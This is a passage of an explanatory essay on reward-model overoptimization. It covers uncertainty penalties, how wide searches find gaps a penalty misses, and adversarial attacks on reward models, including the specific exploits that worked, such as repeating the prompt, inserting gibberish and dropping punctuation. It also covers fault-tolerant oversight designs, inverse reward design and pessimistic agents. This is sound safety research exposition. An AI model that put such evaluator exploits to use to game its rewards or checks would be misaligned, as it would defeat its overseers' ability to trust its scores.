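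The exclusions matter more for some tasks than for others. In school math, typical solutions are often correct, so picking the most predictable answer works well. But an original story or an unexpected proof may be valuable because it is unlike the usual answers. Penalizing novelty therefore probably does more harm than results on the math benchmarks suggest.

Written penalties have a related drawback, because they depend on somebody's idea of a flaw. One of the 20 that Dynalize adopted for counseling applies to replies that qualify an observation with a phrase such as "tell me if this misses the mark". GLM 5.2 classed this as padding that makes a reply less direct, but a counselor might have good reason to invite correction. Fein and colleagues also found that reward models tend to favor confident answers over hedged ones, and the penalty could strengthen that bias.

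Exploits that look like ordinary text are harder to prevent. The growth of lists and the loss of numbers from summaries, which persisted even with separately pretrained ensembles, involve common words and familiar formats. Prediction error and token probabilities would probably miss them, and a limit on the output distribution would only slow them down. Dynalize is more likely to detect them because it looks for patterns across many answers. It is much less likely to detect a wrong dosage in a well-written medical answer, since the sentence looks as ordinary as a correct one and fits no obvious pattern, and a judge without knowledge of the right dose has no basis for marking it wrong.

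## When search targets the penalty itself

Subtracting a penalty from a learned score produces another learned score. Write R(a) for the true value of option a, e(a) for the model's error and u(a) for the estimated uncertainty. The penalized score is then

R(a) + e(a) − λu(a)

A search on the raw score favors options with a large overestimate e, while a search on the penalized score favors options with a large e − λu, which the model overrates by more than the penalty. The lower-bound proof assumes that no such options exist. In practice, uncertainty estimates miss some of them, and the damage depends on how widely and how effectively the optimizer searches.

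### How a wide search finds the gaps

The problem is worst for an agent that plans by searching. A world model predicts the results of each plan, a learned value model rates them, and the agent carries out the plan with the highest rating. Some alignment researchers argue that such an agent is in effect searching for inputs that its own value model overrates. For example, an agent might search all bus timetables for the one its model predicts passengers will like best. The model will mistakenly rate a few strange timetables far too high, and a thorough search will return one of those instead of the best sensible one. A more capable search makes this more likely.

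The same argument applies to corrections for the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler's remedy needs a prior and an error spread for every option, but both are estimates, and a wide search also finds the places where they are wrong.

Suppose the value model overrates every bad plan by 10 points, and the penalty subtracts those 10 points from all but one in 10,000 bad plans, from which it subtracts nothing.

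| Bad plans searched | Expected number without a penalty | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | almost 100% |

The penalty could miss only about one bad plan in 100 million if a search over a million bad plans is to have just a 1 percent chance of finding one it misses. A larger λ wouldn't help, because the missed plans have an estimated uncertainty of zero.

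The error that remains after the penalty is small on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. If its tails were no heavier than a normal distribution's, Afrin and Shihab's bound would limit the winner's expected overrating to 0.53 points in a search over a million plans, but the actual figure is 10. Afrin and Shihab warn that the variance alone doesn't show whether the tails are light enough for the bound to hold.

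Adding models to an ensemble makes it much less likely that their scores for a plan agree closely by chance. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the chance that their sample variance is less than a tenth of the true variance falls from about one in 57 with five models to one in 2,700 with ten and one in 4 million with twenty. But adding models doesn't help with plans that all of them overrate in the same way.

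The table also assumes that the search ignores earlier scores, but planners and reinforcement learning use them to decide what to try next. Once the search finds a bad plan that escapes the penalty, the next thousand proposals may be variations on it that share its flaw. The miss rate measured on random plans then no longer applies. Afrin and Shihab extend their guarantee to adaptive searches, but only if the errors still meet the same assumptions given all earlier proposals and scores. They note that this condition can fail when a policy is trained against its evaluators.

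### Training a model to attack the reward model

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, measured how easily a deliberate search finds such gaps. They used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as an attacker. Its reward for an answer was

R₁ − λR₂

where R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, R₂ is the score from a second reward model, and λ was between 8 and 12. The attacker earned this reward only if R₁ was above the target's average score for ordinary answers. It therefore learned to write answers that the target rated above average and the second model rated very low.

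An attack succeeded if the target scored the answer above an ordinary one while human judges preferred the ordinary one. For comparison, the team also trained policies on the target's score alone, for three times as many steps as gave the best results. The table shows the success rates in percent, based on about 50 examples for each method:

| Reward model under attack | Trained attacker | Ordinary overoptimized policy |
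|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100 | 20 |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83 | 24 |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 79 | 18 |

All three reward models were among the best on a public benchmark, and the attacker was much smaller than any of them. Each had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron-4 to answers without punctuation.

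The two columns show that an ordinary policy trained against the penalty found only a fraction of the failures that a dedicated attacker found. Any penalty tested only by ordinary training may therefore still fail against a stronger search.

An ensemble of different reward models would probably have flagged many of these answers, because attacks on the Skywork model worked only weakly on other reward models and didn't transfer at all between the two Nemotron models. In a separate test with a gold model, the uncertainty measure had a correlation of −0.70 with true quality on the attacker's answers, but only −0.05 on ordinary answers. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that high uncertainty is a useful warning, but that penalizing small differences in uncertainty among ordinary answers mostly adds noise. This suggests penalizing only uncertainty above some threshold, as MOReL's cutoff does, though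 they didn't test that.

They used the attacks to repair the reward model instead. They added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each with an ordinary answer as the winner and an attack as the loser, and trained a new reward model from scratch. Then they attacked the new model and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained with the repaired model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained with a conventional one. In the gold-model test, the repaired model's policies did at least as well as policies trained with an ensemble's mean or with its mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. The main benefit was stability, since the best gold score rose only slightly.

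The repair produced worse policies when many more than 1,000 attacks were added, possibly because the attacks were too similar to one another. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for conventional training.

The attack also can't find errors that both reward models share. With λ = 10, an answer that the target scores at 1 and the second model at −2 gives the attacker a reward of 21. A bad answer that both models score at 3 gives it −27. Training therefore pushes the attacker away from shared errors, and a reward model that withstands the attack may still have all of them. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses bad answers that every model rates highly.

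In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026), the attacking model writes ordinary language and a mapping replaces its tokens with others, so the reward model reads gibberish. This attack doesn't depend on disagreement, and it could in principle expose errors that several models share, but only on such text, which a check for unusual text would probably catch.

A direct attack on a penalized ensemble would look for bad answers that all its members score highly. Training a policy on the penalized score already does this whenever such answers are easier to find than good ones. In the closest experiment so far, by Rentschler and Roberts, a policy learned to satisfy most of four evaluators from different developers. But they didn't penalize disagreement separately or design the policy as an attacker.

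### Whether agents have to plan this way

The argument about planning assumes that the agent aims to find the plan with the highest rating. One reply is that developers shouldn't build such agents, and that people don't plan this way. Someone choosing a holiday compares a few ideas and picks the one that sounds best. They don't search for the description that would impress them most, and they would distrust one that a copywriter had written for that purpose. An agent could similarly care about the outcome and use its ratings only as a rough guide. It would consider few plans, mostly of familiar kinds, and avoid lines of thought likely to mislead it. In the earlier example, an agent that considered only ten bad plans would have a 0.1 percent chance of finding one that the penalty missed.

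Others answer that this only hides the conflict. The agent's idea of the goal comes from training and may differ from what the designers meant. Suppose the timetable agent has learned to care about short waits and proposes buses that come every minute but are too full to board. By the agent's values this is a clever solution, but to the designers it exploits an error. They add that the original argument is strongest against a simple, fixed evaluator facing an enormous range of plans, and that an evaluator is harder to fool if it keeps learning from its mistakes and marks down plans that look suspicious.

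The main disagreement is whether a capable planner will drift toward the errors in its values by default. Skeptics argue that training never rewarded the agent for looking for loopholes, so its habits of thought should lead to ordinary plans. Others respond that an agent good at finding unusual routes to a goal will also find those that exploit the errors, and that preventing it from considering unusual plans would make it less capable.

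The first reply is weaker for reward models used in training. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning select directly for high scores, whatever the resulting policy's goals are, so the policy can exploit the reward model without planning to.

### Designs that expect the evaluator to fail

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, assumes that evaluators will remain exploitable. It divides an alignment method into a main system, which acts in the world, and *helpers*, such as reward models, which train or check the main system. The essay rates the risk of exploitation as high when the main system learns from a helper's scores, because training then rewards exploiting the helper. It rates the risk lower for imitation learning, where the main system copies demonstrations and gains little from exploiting a helper.

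The essay's main evidence that capable systems remain exploitable comes from KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. FAR.AI researchers and their collaborators trained an opponent that beat a superhuman version of KataGo in 97 percent of games, using less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. Because KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, the attacks also test how much planning protects against a flawed evaluation. Searching 32 positions per move was enough to defeat the team's first attack, which exploited a shallow flaw. A later attack on a deeper flaw still won 76 percent of games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, far more than the 2,048 that already make it strongly superhuman.

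The essay estimates a 20 percent chance that researchers will make AI systems robust to catastrophic exploitation before they build *transformative AI* (roughly, AI that changes society on a very large scale). It gives a 45 percent chance that they will do so only afterwards and a 35 percent chance that they never will. The essay describes these estimates as subjective guesses, and results on Go and image recognition may not carry over to more general systems. However, attacks by Bukharin and colleagues two years later showed that large reward models were also easy to exploit.

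The essay therefore favors *fault-tolerant* methods, which limit the damage when a helper fails. It makes several suggestions:

- If a helper isn't needed to train the main system, keep its results out of training and don't let the main system query it.
- Use several helpers of different kinds, such as adversarial tests and tools that inspect a network's internal workings, and treat a warning from any one of them as serious.
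- Start from a policy that imitates people and choose how much further optimization to apply.
- Periodically return the main system to an earlier version and continue training it with the current, improved evaluator. The evaluator then only has to avoid being fooled repeatedly by the same exploit. If the newly trained system behaves differently from the one trained with the old evaluator, the old system may have been exploiting an error.

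Acting on any single warning resembles taking the minimum of an ensemble's scores, except that no optimizer trains against the warnings. The essay says developers can't simply trust an ensemble's output, because exploits often transfer between models and the main system could combine exploits aimed at different members.

Keeping a check out of training is hard, because developers who discard a system that fails the check, change the training and try again are selecting for systems that pass. If a check catches 90 percent of flawed systems and every attempt produces a flawed one, the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes is 65 percent.

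### Treating the reward as evidence

Other proposals change how the agent plans. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the reward function that a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants, to be read in light of the situations the designer had in mind. Their model assumes that

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · V)

where V is the true reward earned by the behavior that the written reward produces in the training environment, and β describes how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

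In their example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that will cross dirt and grass, and forgets that it might encounter lava. Since the training environment contains no lava, a reward that heavily penalizes lava would have produced the same behavior there as one that ignores it. The written reward is therefore no evidence about how good or bad lava is, and the robot remains uncertain about this.

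Suppose reaching the goal adds 10 points and each step on dirt subtracts 1. A short route has two dirt steps and one lava step, while a long route has six dirt steps. The written reward gives lava a value of 0, but the robot assigns equal plausibility to values of −10, −3, 0 and 5.

| Way of planning | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Written reward | 8 | 4 |
| Average plausible reward | 6 | 4 |
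| Worst plausible reward | −2 | 4 |

The robot avoids the lava only if it plans for the worst case. Averaging fails because it amounts to planning with a single reward function, which ignores the robot's uncertainty.

Ensemble members disagree only where training happened to make them differ. Inverse reward design also compares several possible rewards, but these differ wherever the training environment provides no evidence, so a search has less to exploit. In one test, two sensors' readings of the terrain matched during training but differed on lava, which registered as the goal on one sensor and as grass on the other. An agent that followed the written reward could head for the lava, while the cautious agent using inverse reward design went to a place that registered as the goal on both sensors.

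In experiments in small grid worlds, cautious agents entered lava much less often than agents that took the written reward literally. Both kinds of agent did worse when a classifier first labeled each square as dirt, grass or goal. The classifier sometimes labeled lava as the goal, which misled the literal agent. The cautious agent's inference became harder because the labels aren't a linear function of the raw observations. It had to find a linear reward that matched the behavior in training and also estimate how uncertain that reward was.

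Caution can lose reward even when it works as intended. If the unknown terrain were gold worth 50 points, the robot in the table would still take the long route and lose 54 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that the robot should ask the designer. A follow-up, *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), describes the cautious policy as picking actions whose reward has low variance across the plausible reward functions. Taken literally, that can be even more restrictive. If the plausible values of the terrain were 5, 20 and 50, a robot using the worst-case rule would cross it, but a robot minimizing variance would not.

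The method also requires the set of plausible rewards to include something close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used only rewards that were weighted sums of features, and they warn that if the features were each square's red, green and blue values, probably no such sum would describe what the designer wants. Their model of the designer treats mistakes as random, which leaves out systematic biases. The robot also has to solve a planning problem each time it evaluates a candidate reward, which is slow in complex environments.

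### The worst case over possible worlds

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealized agent that is uncertain about how the whole world works, including which rewards it will receive. It considers a very large set of world models and updates its belief in each one as it observes more. At every step, it selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then picks the plan with the best worst case across these models.

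For example, suppose there are four world models and two plans, with values between 0 and 1:

| World model | Belief | Familiar plan | New plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 12% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 3% | 0.5 | 0 |

At β = 0.95, the agent keeps the first three models, and the new plan scores higher than the familiar one, 0.8 to 0.4. At β = 0.98, it keeps all four, and the familiar plan scores higher, 0.4 to 0.

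An agent this cautious would learn little by itself, so it can let a *mentor*, such as a person, choose an action when the mentor seems likely to achieve much more than the agent's own cautious plan, or when every plan has a worst case of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking the mentor falls toward zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns 0.5, and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

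The safety result concerns events that have never happened. For any such event, the set includes a "disaster" model that matches the real world until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation can count against this model relative to the true one before the event happens. If β is high enough, the agent always keeps it, so any plan that would cause the event has a worst case of zero. Write w for the agent's initial belief in the disaster model. The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least

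1 − (1 − β)/w

If w is 0.001, β = 0.99999 guarantees a probability of at least 99 percent, while β = 0.95 gives no guarantee. The designers don't need to describe the event or even think of it. The mentor may still cause it.

This directly addresses the problem of a search exploiting its own penalty. As long as the true world model is among those the agent keeps, no plan's worst-case value can exceed its true value, however many plans the agent considers. An ensemble of five reward models does not guarantee this, because it may contain neither a correct model nor anything like the disaster models.

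The assumptions are correspondingly strong. The agent's set of world models must include an accurate model of the real world, and another set must include an accurate model of how the mentor chooses actions. The event must also be simple enough for the world models to detect. Cohen and Hutter give no practical algorithm for a powerful agent. They prove only that the agent matches the mentor in the long run, and they don't say how long that takes.

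The guarantee also applies to good and bad events alike. An agent cautious enough to avoid causing the first accident of some kind may also avoid discovering the first cure for a disease. And the guarantee protects only against new events. If human raters have rewarded flattery from the start, flattery has a precedent, and the agent's world models will correctly predict that it earns a high reward.
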